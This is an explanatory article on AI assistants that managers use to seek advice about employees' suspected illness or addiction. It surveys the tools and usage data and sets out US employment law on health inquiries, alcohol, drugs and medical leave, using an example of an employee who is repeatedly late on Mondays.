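# AI assistants that advise managers about employees' health and addiction

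## What are these assistants, and what do managers use them for?

A manager-facing assistant is any AI tool that a manager consults about the people who report to them. The term covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as products that employers buy for their human resources (HR) departments. Most current assistants run on a large language model, a type of AI that responds to text with text. Managers use them to draft appraisals, look up company policy and rehearse awkward conversations. Some of those conversations concern an employee who seems depressed, keeps calling in sick, or appears to be drinking or using drugs, so the manager is seeking advice about another person's health.

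For example, a manager might write that a team member has been late on four of five Mondays and that a colleague smelled alcohol on him, conclude that he must be an alcoholic, and ask whether the company can fire him.

Some claims in that message are much better supported than others. The manager can check the lateness against a log, but heard about the smell from someone else. The message gives no date for the smell, so it may not have been on one of the Mondays. "He must be an alcoholic" is a health inference, a conclusion about someone's health drawn from other facts, and here those facts are weak evidence. Nothing in the message suggests that anyone has asked the man why he was late.

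The manager will read the reply and perhaps act on it. The employee is the third party. The conversation is about him, but he takes no part in it and cannot correct the count or explain the Mondays. The colleague who smelled alcohol is also absent, and may not expect the manager to repeat the remark to an assistant. The employer pays all three and would carry out any dismissal. The tool vendor supplies the assistant, and the model developer trains the language model inside it. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT, but many HR vendors build their products on another company's model.

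A manager has options other than firing the employee. One is to point the employee to an employee assistance programme (EAP), a confidential counselling and referral service that the employer pays for. The manager can do this without knowing what is wrong, or whether anything is. Another is a reasonable accommodation, a change to the job or workplace that lets a person with a disability do the work, such as a later start on the morning after a treatment session. A third is escalation, which means handing the question from the assistant to a trained person, such as an HR specialist, a lawyer or an occupational doctor.

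In US law, a disability-related inquiry is a question likely to bring out information about a disability, such as asking the man about past treatment for drinking. US law also covers people regarded as disabled, meaning those whom an employer treats badly because of an impairment it believes they have, whether or not they have it. European and British data law gives special protection to "special category data", which includes data about health. Some newer rules apply to automated decision systems, meaning software that makes, or materially helps to make, a decision about a person. Whether a chatbot's answer to "can we fire him?" materially helps to make a decision depends a good deal on what the manager does next.

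### General chatbots

When a manager uses a general chatbot, the message goes to the servers of the company that runs it, and the model answers from its training and what the manager has typed. The software also gives the model the developer's standing instructions, the earlier part of the conversation and, if the manager has left a memory feature on, notes from previous chats. The model has no attendance log or copy of the company's absence policy unless the manager supplies them. Workplace editions can have access to more information, since an employer may connect them to the manager's mail and files. The type of account and its settings determine how long the text is kept, whether the developer may train on it and whether the employer can retrieve it. With a personal account, the employer may have no copy, in which case HR cannot see the conversation.

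The most detailed figures on this kind of use come from Resume Builder, a website that sells help with CVs. In June 2025 it commissioned an online survey of 1,342 American managers with direct reports. About 65% said they used AI at work, and 94% of those, or about six in ten of the whole sample, used it to make decisions about the people under them. Of the managers who used AI for these decisions, 91% used it to assess performance and 88% to draft performance improvement plans, the written targets that often precede a dismissal. 66% used it for layoffs and 64% for terminations. Asked which tool they relied on most, 53% of the AI users named ChatGPT, 29% Microsoft's Copilot and 16% Google's Gemini. Only 3% mainly used something else, so few relied mainly on products built for HR.

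Taken at face value, the termination figure means that roughly four in ten of all the managers surveyed had used AI in deciding whether to fire someone, but the narrow sample and loose question wording are reasons to discount it. Respondents came from the polling platform Pollfish and had to be at least 25, with a household income of at least $75,000, an associate degree or more, and a job at a company with more than 11 employees. Those filters probably excluded many of the shift supervisors in shops and warehouses who deal with lateness every week. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) pointed out that the data do not show whether managers use the tools, for example, to organise notes for a review or to ask a chatbot whom to lay off. Health does not appear among the uses that Resume Builder listed.

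The answers about supervision and training are harder to dismiss, because respondents had little reason to make themselves look careless. Among the managers who used AI on their teams, 5% said they let it make decisions without human input all the time, 16% often and 24% sometimes, though nearly all said they would step in if they disagreed with a recommendation. About 32% had received formal training on the ethical use of AI in managing people, 43% had received informal guidance, and 24% had received neither. Yet 71% were confident that AI could make fair and unbiased decisions about employees. A manager without training may not notice that the legal risk in the message comes from the sentence "he must be an alcoholic".

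The law firm Proskauer read the same survey as a sign that managers may be using AI more than their employers realise. A majority of the respondents said their company encouraged them to use AI in managing people, but a company can encourage AI use in general without knowing that a manager has used a personal AI account to discuss an employee's suspected alcoholism.

More recent surveys had similar findings, although each comes from a company with a product to sell. The Predictive Index, which sells behavioural assessments of employees, questioned 399 managers and 208 chief executives and business leaders in July 2026. According to HRD's *Should managers be using AI for difficult conversations?*, 72% of the managers said public AI tools helped with conversations about people, and 44% admitted to entering employee names or performance details. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that the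 44% had entered names *and* performance details. The difference matters because a story about lateness and alcohol may not identify an employee unless a name is attached. Only 45% of the organisations had a formal written policy on the subject.

The Predictive Index's *Is Your Organization Adopting AI, or Is AI Adopting Your Organization?* advises employers to give AI specifics on how an employee communicates, processes feedback and "responds under pressure". The company makes its money from assessments of this kind. The added detail would probably make the AI's advice less generic, but it would also put more about the employee's character, and quite possibly some health information, into the system.

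In the *2026 AI Workplace Impact Report*, from the presentation-software company Beautiful.ai, 53% of managers said they used only tools their employer had officially approved, while 42% were open to using tools regardless of formal regulations.

### Company HR agents

An HR agent is an assistant that the employer installs and connects to its policies and personnel systems. It can answer questions about leave and carry out tasks such as filing a transfer. The best documented one is AskHR, which IBM built for its own workforce. IBM sells the underlying software, watsonx Orchestrate, so its accounts of AskHR are also advertising, but they are specific about how it works.

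IBM built AskHR in response to a shrinking HR budget. It merged some 25 separate chatbots for questions about programmes and benefits under one interface and then, as IBM's *AskHR* recounts, told all 21,000 first-line managers that they would no longer have a dedicated HR partner. It also shut the global HR email address and phone number. Satisfaction with HR fell to −35 on a scale from −100 to +100, then later climbed to +74 as IBM added features and made it quicker to reach a human expert. In 2025 AskHR handled more than 16 million messages. In a company organised like this, a manager who would once have rung an HR partner about a team member's drinking can reach that person only through the assistant.

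IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI* (2025) describes a system in which a language model classifies each message and routes it to an HR domain, such as benefits, payroll, or career and skills. The system then either starts a task or writes a reply. It has access to some 7,000 policy pages and connects to Workday and SAP, two widely used systems for personnel and business records. An employee who asks about the sickness policy gets an answer based on the local rules. Managers can also use the system to start transfers and change compensation. IBM puts adoption among managers at 99%, which is unsurprising because it closed the other routes to HR support.

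The message about the late Mondays fits none of those three domains well. An agent with links like these could in principle replace the manager's recollection of four late Mondays with the actual log, and could find an approved leave arrangement that explains them. It could also reveal medical details that the manager shouldn't see, so the permissions the employer has set matter a great deal. The message is now stored in the employer's system, where it may become evidence of what the company believed about the man and when. IBM doesn't state in either account how long it keeps such messages or who in the company can read them.

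IBM also claims a 94% "containment rate", the share of common questions that the agent resolves without passing them to a person. Burleigh (2024), in *The CHRO of IBM reveals what went wrong*, gave the figure as 94% of employee queries, which makes the tool look far more autonomous than it is. Requests for payslips and holiday dates are plentiful and easy, so a high rate is very little evidence of how the tool would handle a suspected addiction. Burleigh also reported that AskHR directs people with a more sensitive issue to arrange a meeting with an HR leader, and that humans still handle low performance and misconduct. On that description, the running example would be escalated to a person. The description dates from July 2024, before IBM rebuilt AskHR around autonomous agents, but in the 2025 account human advisers still handle the more complex needs.

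### AI coaches

An AI coach is a chatbot that an employer buys to help managers practise and plan the parts of their job that involve people, such as giving feedback, preparing reviews and dealing with conflict. Valence sells one called Nadia. *AI Coaching Platform Valence Secures Series B Funding* (Bowden, 2025) reports more than 50 deployments by September 2025, with customers including Delta Air Lines, Experian, Kraft Heinz and General Mills. Nadia's use has since moved close to formal appraisal. Valence's *How Delta Used AI Coaching to Improve Performance Reviews* reports 21,171 sessions at the airline and a 90% cut in the time spent writing reviews. According to Valence's *The Future of AI-Enabled Leadership with Experian's Chief Talent Officer, Lesley Wilkinson*, Experian is extending the coach to 22,000 employees and has integrated it into its performance management.

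An AI coach usually has context that a general chatbot lacks. Bowden describes a "memory-and-context engine" and a version of Nadia fitted to each company's culture, workflows and leadership models. If a manager complained about an employee in March, the coach may bring that up in June, and a remark made in irritation can become part of the context for all its later advice. People also seem to confide more over time. According to Valence's *Nadia 2.0*, new managers typically start with personal anxiety, conflict with peers and how to handle their own boss, and get to team leadership later.

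Valence's *Trust & Security* promises that conversations stay confidential, that the company does not train its model on them, and that employers with more than 25 active users receive only aggregated, anonymised reports. Valence keeps the data for the life of the contract, and AI experts and certified coaches regularly review the coaching. (Valence also lists termination among the topics its guardrails restrict, so Nadia might decline part of the question.) These promises protect the manager who is typing much more than the employee. A claim that the employee is an alcoholic can stay for years in a database he has never heard of, and confidentiality makes it less likely that anyone will tell him about it.

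The only evidence of what managers bring to Nadia is an analysis by its vendor, Valence. *What 1 Million AI Coaching Conversations Reveal* (2026) ranks performance management first and leadership and communication second, at 22%. Two thirds of the conflicts were about relationships and communication, and users were most often in conflict with their direct reports. Valence takes this as proof of an unmet need among managers, which its own product serves. Still, the finding is plausible, and it makes the late-Mondays message an ordinary use of Nadia. The figure closest to health concerns people who may leave their jobs. Burnout and overwork, which Valence does not separate, made up 31% of the reasons.

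### Tools for complaints, investigations, leave and accommodation

If the manager reports the matter in a large company, it goes to an employee relations team, the part of HR that deals with complaints, misconduct and discipline. The manager's words go into a case file with attendance records, interview notes and any earlier complaints. Investigators read the file, lawyers may read it, and if the employee sues, a court may too. AI tools now draft and summarise a fair amount of the material in these files.

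HR Acuity sells software for managing these cases and surveys its market every year. Its *Workplace Risk is Rising Faster Than Companies Can Respond* (2026), which announced the study released that June, reports that 70% of employee relations teams had experimented with AI or actively deployed it during 2025. Teams most often used it to draft investigation reports that a human then had to review (46%) and to summarise interview transcripts (45%). About 21% used it to look for trends across cases, up from 5% a year earlier. The survey covered 274 American organisations with at least 1,000 employees and had a margin of error of 5.9 percentage points.

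The 70% figure counts a team that tried a summary once the same as a team that uses AI on every case. HR Acuity's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policy*, a guide on the company's website, cites the same study for the claim that 81% of teams are using AI. The margin of error is too small to account for the gap, and HR Acuity doesn't explain it. The 70% figure is safer to use because it comes with a description of what it measures.

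Heavy workloads give these teams a reason to rely on the software. HR Acuity counted 145.5 cases and 0.68 employee relations staff per 1,000 employees in 2025, or about 214 cases a year for each staff member. In its *Tenth Annual Employee Relations Benchmark Study*, HR Acuity warns that understaffed teams may be tempted to rely on AI output without disciplined review. In the running example, a model that summarizes ten pages in one could present a manager's guess, "he must be an alcoholic", as a fact about the employee.

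Other tools process requests for leave or accommodation. The employee, or someone acting for him, rather than the manager, asks for time off or a change to the job, and the software collects forms and medical certificates, tracks deadlines and may suggest an outcome. It therefore holds actual medical information, while the other tools mostly hold a manager's impressions. The message about the Mondays would not normally begin in such a system, but it could lead to a request there if the man replies that he is in treatment and needs Monday mornings free. There would then be two records about him, one describing him as unreliable and another containing the explanation, and the manager may see only the first.

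### How often the question comes up

There seems to be no public count of how many managers ask an assistant about an employee's health or addiction. The surveys cover raises and firings, and the vendors' categories go no further than burnout. There is indirect evidence from HR Acuity's study, in which 59% of organisations named mental health challenges as a reason for rising HR caseloads. An HR partner at Frontier Airlines told HR Acuity that more people were seeking help with their mental health and that they needed accommodations and a different level of support than before.

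The other way to judge is by how common the conditions are. The official American source is the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a yearly household survey by the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA). The 2025 round uses self-reports from more than 60,000 people (SAMHSA, 2026). SAMHSA estimates how many adults have a mental illness with a model that predicts from survey answers how likely each person is to have one. Statisticians built the model using clinicians' interviews with a sample of the adults who took part in 2023 and 2024. The model is new, so the latest estimates may differ from those SAMHSA published before, according to its *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases*.

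The manager says "alcoholic", but the survey counts substance use disorders. SAMHSA's *Substance Use Disorder in the Past Year* (2025) describes these as impairment caused by repeated use of alcohol or other drugs. The impairment can include ill health, disability, or failure to meet responsibilities at work, school or home. Lateness could be part of this impairment, but only if the drinking causes it. AskEARN's *Substance Use Disorder (SUD) in the Workplace*, a guide for employers, uses "addiction" only for the stage at which the disorder has become a chronic condition that is treatable but generally not curable.

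In 2025, nearly 45 million Americans aged 12 or older (15.3%) met the criteria for a substance use disorder, according to SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health*. About one in eleven people in that age group, or 25.7 million, met the criteria for an alcohol use disorder. Rates are higher among working-age adults. Averaged over 2022 to 2024, 22.4% of adults aged 26 to 49 had a substance use disorder, compared with 17.9% of all adults.

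These headline figures mix people with jobs and people without, but older SAMHSA reports give figures for workers alone. SAMHSA's *Substance Use Disorder and Serious Psychological Distress by Employment Status* reports that in 2004 and 2005, 10.6% of full-time workers aged 18 to 64 had a substance use disorder and 10.2% had serious psychological distress in the past year. Of the 2.9 million full-time workers who had both, nearly 60% had received treatment for neither. A later report, SAMHSA's *10.8 Million Full-Time Workers Have a Substance Use Disorder* (2014), covers 2008 to 2012. SAMHSA has changed its survey methods since both reports, which may explain some or all of the rise from 10.6% to today's rates.

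Even at the old rate of 10.6%, a team of eight full-time workers would have about a 59% chance of including at least one person with a substance use disorder, if each worker's risk were independent. At the recent rate for all adults, the chance would be about 79%. Most managers have therefore probably supervised someone with such a disorder, whether or not they knew it.

Many of those employees have a reason to hide an addiction from their managers. The Addiction Policy Forum, an American advocacy group, reports that 34.9% of people who gave reasons for not getting treatment in the 2025 survey feared what would happen if others learned of it, such as losing a job, a home or custody of their children.

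## What may an American employer ask and do when a manager suspects illness or addiction?

Under American law, an employer may generally act on what an employee does at work, but not on a guess about his health. Most of the rules come from the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), which bars employers from discriminating because of a disability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the ADA's employment rules and publishes guidance on them. Two EEOC documents are the most useful for a manager who suspects a drinking problem. *Enforcement Guidance on Disability-Related Inquiries and Medical Examinations of Employees* (2000) covers health questions and tests, and *Applying Performance and Conduct Standards to Employees with Disabilities* covers discipline.

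Courts are not bound by guidance of this kind and sometimes disagree with it. In 1998 a federal appeals court ruled that a grocer could require a produce clerk who said he was HIV-positive to have a medical examination, and two years later the EEOC wrote that the court was wrong. The agency's formal regulations carry more weight. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review, cites an appeals decision that treated the EEOC's power to define disability by regulation as a prime example of authority Congress expressly delegated.

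### Who is covered

The ADA applies to private, state and local government employers with at least 15 employees. Federal agencies follow the same rules under a different statute. A person has a disability if a physical or mental impairment substantially limits a major life activity, if they have a record of such an impairment, or if the employer regards them as having one. Congress widened this definition in 2008, so a condition in remission now counts if it would substantially limit a major life activity when active. For most claims the person must also be "qualified", meaning able to do the essential parts of the job with or without a reasonable accommodation.

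The limits on health questions protect more people. In the EEOC's view, they cover every employee, disabled or not, because making someone prove a disability before objecting to questions about it would defeat the limits' purpose. Some courts had disagreed when the EEOC wrote this. On the EEOC's reading, the man who comes in late on Mondays could challenge an improper question about alcoholism even if he has never had a drinking problem.

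### When an employer may ask about health

The EEOC counts some actions as disability-related inquiries even if the employer never speaks to the employee. These include asking a coworker, relative or doctor about the employee's disability, and using secret methods such as searching the employee's belongings to confirm a suspicion about illness. The EEOC cites a case in which an employer searched the office of an employee it knew was sick and found a letter showing that he had AIDS.

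A medical examination is a procedure or test for finding out about someone's physical or mental impairments or health. A test is more likely to count as one if a health professional gives or interprets it, or if its designers meant it to reveal an impairment, but no single feature is essential.

An employer may ask a current employee a disability-related question, or require a medical examination, only if doing so is "job-related and consistent with business necessity". In general, the employer must reasonably believe, on objective evidence, that a medical condition will impair the employee's ability to perform essential job functions or will make him a direct threat. The employer must have that evidence before it asks, and can't rely on the employee's answer to justify the question.

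Two of the EEOC's examples show how much evidence an employer needs before asking medical questions. In the first, a supervisor finds an employee asleep at his desk. She may ask him to explain, but she may not demand medical documents, because he might have a second job or trouble at home. If he answers that he has sleep apnoea, she then has grounds to ask medical questions. In the second, an employee with a clean record becomes careless, withdrawn and belligerent within weeks, and gives nonsensical answers when her supervisor asks what is happening. Her employer may ask whether she is ill, require medical documentation or send her to an employee assistance programme. An employee who has been late on four Mondays is much closer to the first example than the second.

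Employers may also act on reliable information from other people. The EEOC suggests considering the informant's relationship to the employee, the seriousness of the condition, what motive the informant might have, how the informant learned of the condition, and what other evidence exists. In one of its examples, Kim takes extended leave after her mother's death, and a rumour about depression spreads. A teammate reports that people say she has been talking to herself and making threats, though he has seen none of it. Her manager, who sees her daily, hasn't seen it either, and the coworkers he speaks to don't confirm it, so he may not ask her medical questions. But if several customers independently complain that a telephone agent keeps asking them to repeat themselves and still gets their orders wrong, the employer may ask about his hearing.

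A direct threat is a significant risk of substantial harm that an accommodation cannot remove or sufficiently reduce. The employer has to assess the person's present ability to do their specific job safely, using current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence. It should consider how long the risk will last and how severe, likely and imminent the harm is. Because the risk depends on the job, the EEOC says that a city may periodically test a recently hired bus driver for alcohol after he returns from rehabilitation, but a law firm may not do the same to an attorney back from six weeks of residential treatment unless there is evidence that she would pose a direct threat.

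#### Ordered counselling and personality tests

Managers can require a medical examination without realising it, for instance by telling an employee to get psychological counselling. Emily Kroll, an emergency medical technician, became increasingly emotional at work as her affair with a married coworker fell apart, and she had an altercation with a colleague. According to Justia's *Kroll v. White Lake Ambulance Auth* (2014), her supervisor objected to her "immoral" sexual conduct, told her to get counselling, and fired her when she refused. Quimbee's *Kroll v. White Lake Ambulance Authority* adds that the supervisor consulted no medical or psychological professional first, and knew of only one other incident of poor performance, in which Kroll used a phone while operating an ambulance.

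The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 2012 that the counselling was a medical examination. Hinshaw's *Sixth Circuit Discusses ADA and Work Related Medical Exams Involving Psychological Issues* explains that the court overturned a judgment for the employer in 2014 because there was still a factual dispute over whether the order was job-related and consistent with business necessity. The court did not decide whether the employer had broken the law. Even so, the case shows the legal risk of telling a manager to make an employee see a counsellor, which an assistant could easily do.

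The 2012 decision in *Emily Kroll v. White Lake Ambulance Authority* (Midpage) drew on *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center*. Rent-A-Center, a furniture and appliance rental chain, required employees who wanted promotion to take tests that included the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire clinicians use to help diagnose mental illness. The company argued that it had the answers scored only for traits relevant to work, not to diagnose anyone. In 2005 the Seventh Circuit held that the test was still a medical examination, because its designers meant it, at least in part, to reveal mental illness, and because using it could hurt the job prospects of someone with such an illness. A test of honesty or habits is not a medical examination under this rule. But an employer that bought software to detect depression would take a legal risk even if it called the output a personality score.

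### Alcohol and drugs

Addiction is a disability with extra rules, as Taylor, Goldstein and Lowe (2011) point out in *Drugs, Alcohol and Conduct Rules Under the ADA*. Someone who currently uses drugs illegally has no protection when the employer acts because of that use, and courts have treated people who stopped only a few weeks earlier as current users. Under the U.S. Code's *Illegal use of drugs and alcohol* (2019), this exclusion does not apply to a person who has completed supervised rehabilitation and no longer uses drugs, or to someone whom the employer wrongly believes to be using them.

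Alcohol is legal, so the exclusion for current users does not apply to it. An employee with an alcohol use disorder can be disabled and protected even while still drinking, if the condition meets the general definition. (British disability law, by contrast, excludes alcohol addiction, while Canadian human rights law treats it as a disability.)

That protection does not excuse the effects of drinking on someone's work. The EEOC says an employer need not tolerate problems such as lateness, absence, insubordination and accidents from an alcoholic employee if it would not tolerate them from others. The employer may also ban alcohol at work and forbid employees to be under its influence there. In one of the EEOC's examples, a police officer crashes on agency property and is charged with drink-driving. When the agency dismisses him a month later, he says the accident made him realise that he is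 an alcoholic and that he is getting treatment. The agency may still dismiss him.

The employer must, however, apply the same standard to everyone. In another EEOC example, similar to the late Mondays, an employer is lax about punctuality, and an employee whose supervisor knows he is a recovered alcoholic comes in late. His punctuality is no worse than his colleagues', and nothing connects the lateness to drinking, but the supervisor takes it as a sign of relapse and reprimands him. The reprimand violates the ADA. A manager who asks an assistant about one employee's lateness without mentioning whether others are also late has left out the fact that would decide that case.

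#### Asking about drinking

The EEOC allows an employer to ask an employee whether he has been drinking, but it does not list questions about drinking habits among those it permits. In a letter about job applicants, the EEOC explained that an employer may ask whether an applicant drinks, but that asking how much he drinks is likely to reveal an alcohol-related disability. The 2000 guidance applies the same test of what counts as disability-related to current employees. Questions about past drug addiction, or about whether someone has ever been in rehabilitation, are also restricted.

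Lawyers who advise employers recommend much the same limits. Troutman's *Speaking of Disabled* warns against asking any employee how much he drinks or whether he has ever had treatment for alcoholism. The Employer Handbook's *Blame it on the a a a a a alcohol* says the right time to ask about an alcohol problem is "almost never", though it describes a company that did so and avoided liability in a federal court. After reviewing an employee's corporate card expense reports, the company asked whether he had an alcohol problem and about his drinking in general. An assistant that presented this one case as a general rule would be giving risky advice.

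| Question to the employee | Disability-related inquiry? |
|---|---|
| Why were you late on Monday? | No |
| Are you feeling all right? | No |
| Have you been drinking today? | No |
| Are you using illegal drugs? | No |
| How much do you drink? | Yes |
| Have you ever had treatment for alcoholism? | Yes |
| What medication do you take? | Yes |

A "yes" in the table means that the employer may legally ask the question only if it has objective evidence or some other recognised justification.

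Under the ADA, a breath, blood or urine test for alcohol is a medical examination, but a test for current illegal drug use is not. An employer may still test for alcohol if it reasonably believes that an employee is under the influence at work. SHRM's *Drunk at Work*, an article from the main American association of HR professionals, counts slurred speech, impaired movement and the smell of alcohol as reasonable cause.

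#### Prescriptions, cannabis and transport jobs

The ADA follows federal drug law in defining illegal drug use. The U.S. Code section *Illegal use of drugs* excludes drugs taken under the supervision of a licensed health professional, so taking prescribed opioids, or methadone to treat an addiction, is not illegal use. Fisher Phillips' *EEOC Issues New Workplace Guidance on Opioid Use and Reasonable Accommodation Considerations* explains that an employer who wants to remove such an employee from a job for safety reasons needs objective evidence of a significant risk of substantial harm, not just the name of the drug.

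State legalisation does not make cannabis use lawful for ADA purposes, because the ADA relies on federal law to define illegal drug use. A state may still protect the employee under its own law. California and New York, for example, restrict employers from punishing off-duty cannabis use, with exceptions, but neither requires employers to accept impairment at work. An assistant therefore needs to know which state the employee works in to answer questions about cannabis use properly.

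Some transport workers fall under separate federal rules. The ADA leaves the Department of Transportation's rules in place, so under the U.S. Code, employers subject to them may test people in safety-sensitive jobs for illegal drugs and on-duty impairment by alcohol, and remove those who test positive from those duties. Interstate bus and truck drivers must also have a medical examination at least every two years. If the man who comes in late on Mondays drives a truck between states, the company may have duties that it wouldn't have if he were an accountant.

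### How a guess becomes a "regarded as" claim

An employer can break the ADA by acting on an illness that the employee does not have. Since the 2008 amendments, the employee has to show that the employer took a step such as discipline or dismissal because of an actual or perceived impairment, but not that the impairment limits him or that the employer thought it did. The EEOC notes that this kind of claim does not cover an impairment that is both minor and expected to last six months or less, so an employee fired over a cold would not have a claim. It would be hard to describe alcoholism as minor or short-lived. An employee covered only on this basis has no right to an accommodation, and he may have no impairment to accommodate.

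Managers who are trying to be kind often create evidence for a disability discrimination claim. The EEOC warns that an employer's comments about a condition or its treatment can lead to a claim, and advises managers to discuss the conduct instead. Acting on a general belief about what alcoholics do can also lead to one. In 2014 the EEOC considered a programme under which employees could lose their jobs for drinking off duty, although some had never tested positive, none had performed badly, and no one suspected them of impairment at work. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC replied that an employer may not merely speculate that people who are alcoholics, or whom it perceives as alcoholics, might one day come to work under the influence.

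The employee still has to prove why the employer acted, which is often the hard part. Several appeals courts require him to show that he would have kept his job if the employer had not thought he was impaired. If he was late four times and the company fires everyone who is late that often, he will probably lose, even if his manager believed he was an alcoholic.

The Supreme Court dealt with a related problem of motive in *Raytheon v. Hernandez* (2003). Joel Hernandez had worked for a missile manufacturer for 25 years when he tested positive for cocaine in 1991 and resigned to avoid dismissal. More than two years later he applied to return, with a letter from his Alcoholics Anonymous counsellor about his recovery. The company turned him down, saying it never rehired people who had left because of misconduct. An appeals court ruled that this policy was unlawful when applied to a recovered addict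 whose only offence was the failed test. The Supreme Court held instead that a neutral policy against rehiring is a legitimate reason to reject an applicant, and that the lower court had to consider whether the company had rejected Hernandez because of that policy or because of his history of addiction. The justices did not decide whether the policy disproportionately excluded recovering addicts as a group, because Hernandez had raised that argument too late.

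The employee who rejected the application said she had not known about the applicant's addiction. The Court observed that if this was true, his disability could not have influenced her decision. The manager in the running example would find it very hard to claim the same ignorance, because his own message calls the man an alcoholic. The message would not prove that this belief caused the dismissal.

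### Confidential records, medical leave and HIPAA

The ADA requires employers to keep medical information from inquiries and examinations in files separate from ordinary personnel files. Employers may tell supervisors about necessary restrictions and accommodations, and may share the information with first aid and safety staff and with officials who investigate compliance, with few other exceptions. The EEOC does not even let an employer tell coworkers that someone is receiving an accommodation. If the colleague who smelled alcohol later asks why the man now starts at ten on Mondays, the manager should say that he does not discuss one employee's situation with another.

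The confidentiality rule may not cover everything a manager tells a chatbot about an employee's health. The EEOC extends it to medical information that an employee volunteers, but some courts take a narrower view. In *EEOC v. Thrivent Financial* (2012), a supervisor emailed a programmer who had missed work without notice to ask what was going on, and the programmer replied that he had migraines. The company later mentioned the migraines to people checking his references. The Seventh Circuit found no violation because the supervisor had not known of any illness when sending the email, so the question was not a medical inquiry. The duty to keep medical records confidential probably does not apply to a manager's own guess, such as "He must be an alcoholic," because it came from neither an examination nor a disclosure, even though it could harm the employee if it spread.

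If the man does tell his manager that he is in treatment, and the manager pastes what he said into a personal ChatGPT account, the employer is in a worse legal position. The ADA lets employers share such medical information with only a short list of recipients, which does not include software vendors. An employer might argue that a system it has under contract acts as its agent, but it would struggle to argue this about an account it did not know about.

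#### Leave for treatment

The Family and Medical Leave Act (FMLA) gives eligible employees up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year for a serious health condition and protects their jobs while they are away. It applies to private employers with 50 or more employees. To be eligible, an employee must have worked for the employer for at least a year, including at least 1,250 hours in the past 12 months. Employees can take the leave in pieces, such as single mornings, when there is a medical need.

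Treatment for substance abuse can qualify for protected leave if a health care provider gives it or refers the employee to it, but absence because of the drinking or drug use itself does not qualify. A manager can't tell from the attendance log alone whether an employee who missed Monday morning was at an outpatient clinic, which may be protected, or had a hangover, which is not. An employer may not punish someone for taking leave for treatment. It may still dismiss an employee for substance abuse, even during the leave, if it has an established policy of doing so, has told employees about the policy and applies it evenly.

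The FMLA also limits the manager's access to medical details. The employer may ask for a certificate from the employee's health care provider, but the employee's direct supervisor may never contact the provider. The EEOC points out that when the employee returns from leave, the employer must generally rely on the employee's own provider to judge whether he is fit to work.

#### Why HIPAA rarely applies

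The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds health plans, most health care providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and contractors that handle patient data for them. It does not bind an employer acting as an employer, though many people assume that HIPAA makes all health information private. The rule expressly excludes employment records, even when the employer is a hospital.

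A manager who types a suspicion about an employee's drinking into a chatbot does not violate HIPAA, so a reply telling the manager to "comply with HIPAA" would cite the wrong law. The company that runs the chatbot does not violate HIPAA either, unless it received the information while working for a health plan or provider. The clinic that treats the employee is usually bound by HIPAA, and separate federal rules further restrict many addiction treatment records. The same fact can therefore have much stronger protection in the clinic's files than in the manager's chat history.

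### The late Mondays, step by step

The company can probably fire the man if it would fire anyone else who was late four times in five weeks, but the law does not allow it to fire him because it thinks he is an alcoholic. Most American employment is "at will", which means that an employer can dismiss someone for any lawful reason or for no reason. Union contracts and some state laws set stricter rules.

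Typing the question into a general chatbot is unlikely to be an unlawful inquiry, since the chatbot has no information about the man beyond what the manager gives it. But asking an HR agent with access to leave records whether he has ever taken time off for alcohol treatment looks much like the secret searches that the EEOC treats as inquiries. Courts do not seem to have settled the point, and an employer would be unwise to risk a lawsuit over it.

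The manager may look at this man's attendance log, and should look at everyone else's too. If three other people on the team were late as often and nobody minded, disciplining him alone would resemble the EEOC's example of the recovered alcoholic. The log should also show whether any of the Mondays were approved leave, but the manager doesn't need to see the medical reason.

The manager may ask the colleague when and where he smelled alcohol, and whether the man was working at the time, because these questions are about conduct. Asking "Do you think he has a drinking problem?" is an inquiry about a possible disability, and the rule on such inquiries also covers questions to coworkers. The colleague is a better witness than the teammate who repeated rumours about Kim, because he smelled the alcohol himself. But one report of a smell, with no date, is not strong evidence that the man has a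 medical condition that affects his work.

**Talking to the employee.** The manager can list the dates the employee was late, explain what time the job starts and ask why he was late. The manager can also ask whether the company could do anything to help him arrive on time. The EEOC suggests a question of this kind because the manager can ask it without mentioning disability. If the employee says his train broke down, the manager can treat the lateness as a transport problem.

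If the employee seems drunk during the conversation, the manager may lawfully ask whether he has been drinking. SHRM's article recommends a more cautious approach, which is to describe what the manager sees without mentioning alcohol, in words such as "I am concerned by your unsteady gait and slurred words". This is safer because the symptoms could come from a stroke or low blood sugar. Signs like these could also justify an alcohol test that day, but an old report of a smell or the fact that it is Monday could not.

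The conversation becomes risky when the manager asks how much the man drinks, whether he has been in rehab, or what medication he takes. It is also risky to tell him that he needs help for his alcoholism.

**Offering help.** The manager may mention the EAP, preferably in the words the company uses with everyone. If the man contacts it, an EAP counsellor may ask about his health, provided that the counsellor does not act for the employer, must not share what he learns with the people who make employment decisions, and has no power over the man's job. When alcoholism has led to misconduct, the EEOC allows an employer to suggest the EAP instead of discipline or alongside it, but does not require the employer to suggest it. Ordering the man into counselling on the present evidence could lead him to make the same argument as Emily Kroll.

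If the employee says that he is an alcoholic, the manager has heard it from the best source and should pass it to HR to be kept in a separate medical file. In a similar example from the EEOC, an employee with several warnings for lateness receives a final written one. She then says that she is an alcoholic, that she is late because of drinking the night before, and that she needs treatment. The employer may leave the warning in place and need not let her start later to recover from hangovers. But it must grant her request for a month's leave to enter a rehabilitation programme, unless this would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense.

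She had to ask for the leave. If an employee mentions alcoholism but requests nothing, the employer may ask whether an accommodation would prevent further problems, though the EEOC does not generally expect the employer to bring up accommodation. In the law firm Littler's view, the duty to discuss accommodation also begins when the employer becomes aware that one is necessary. If a manager has written that the man "must be" an alcoholic, it is a little harder for the employer to deny that it was aware.

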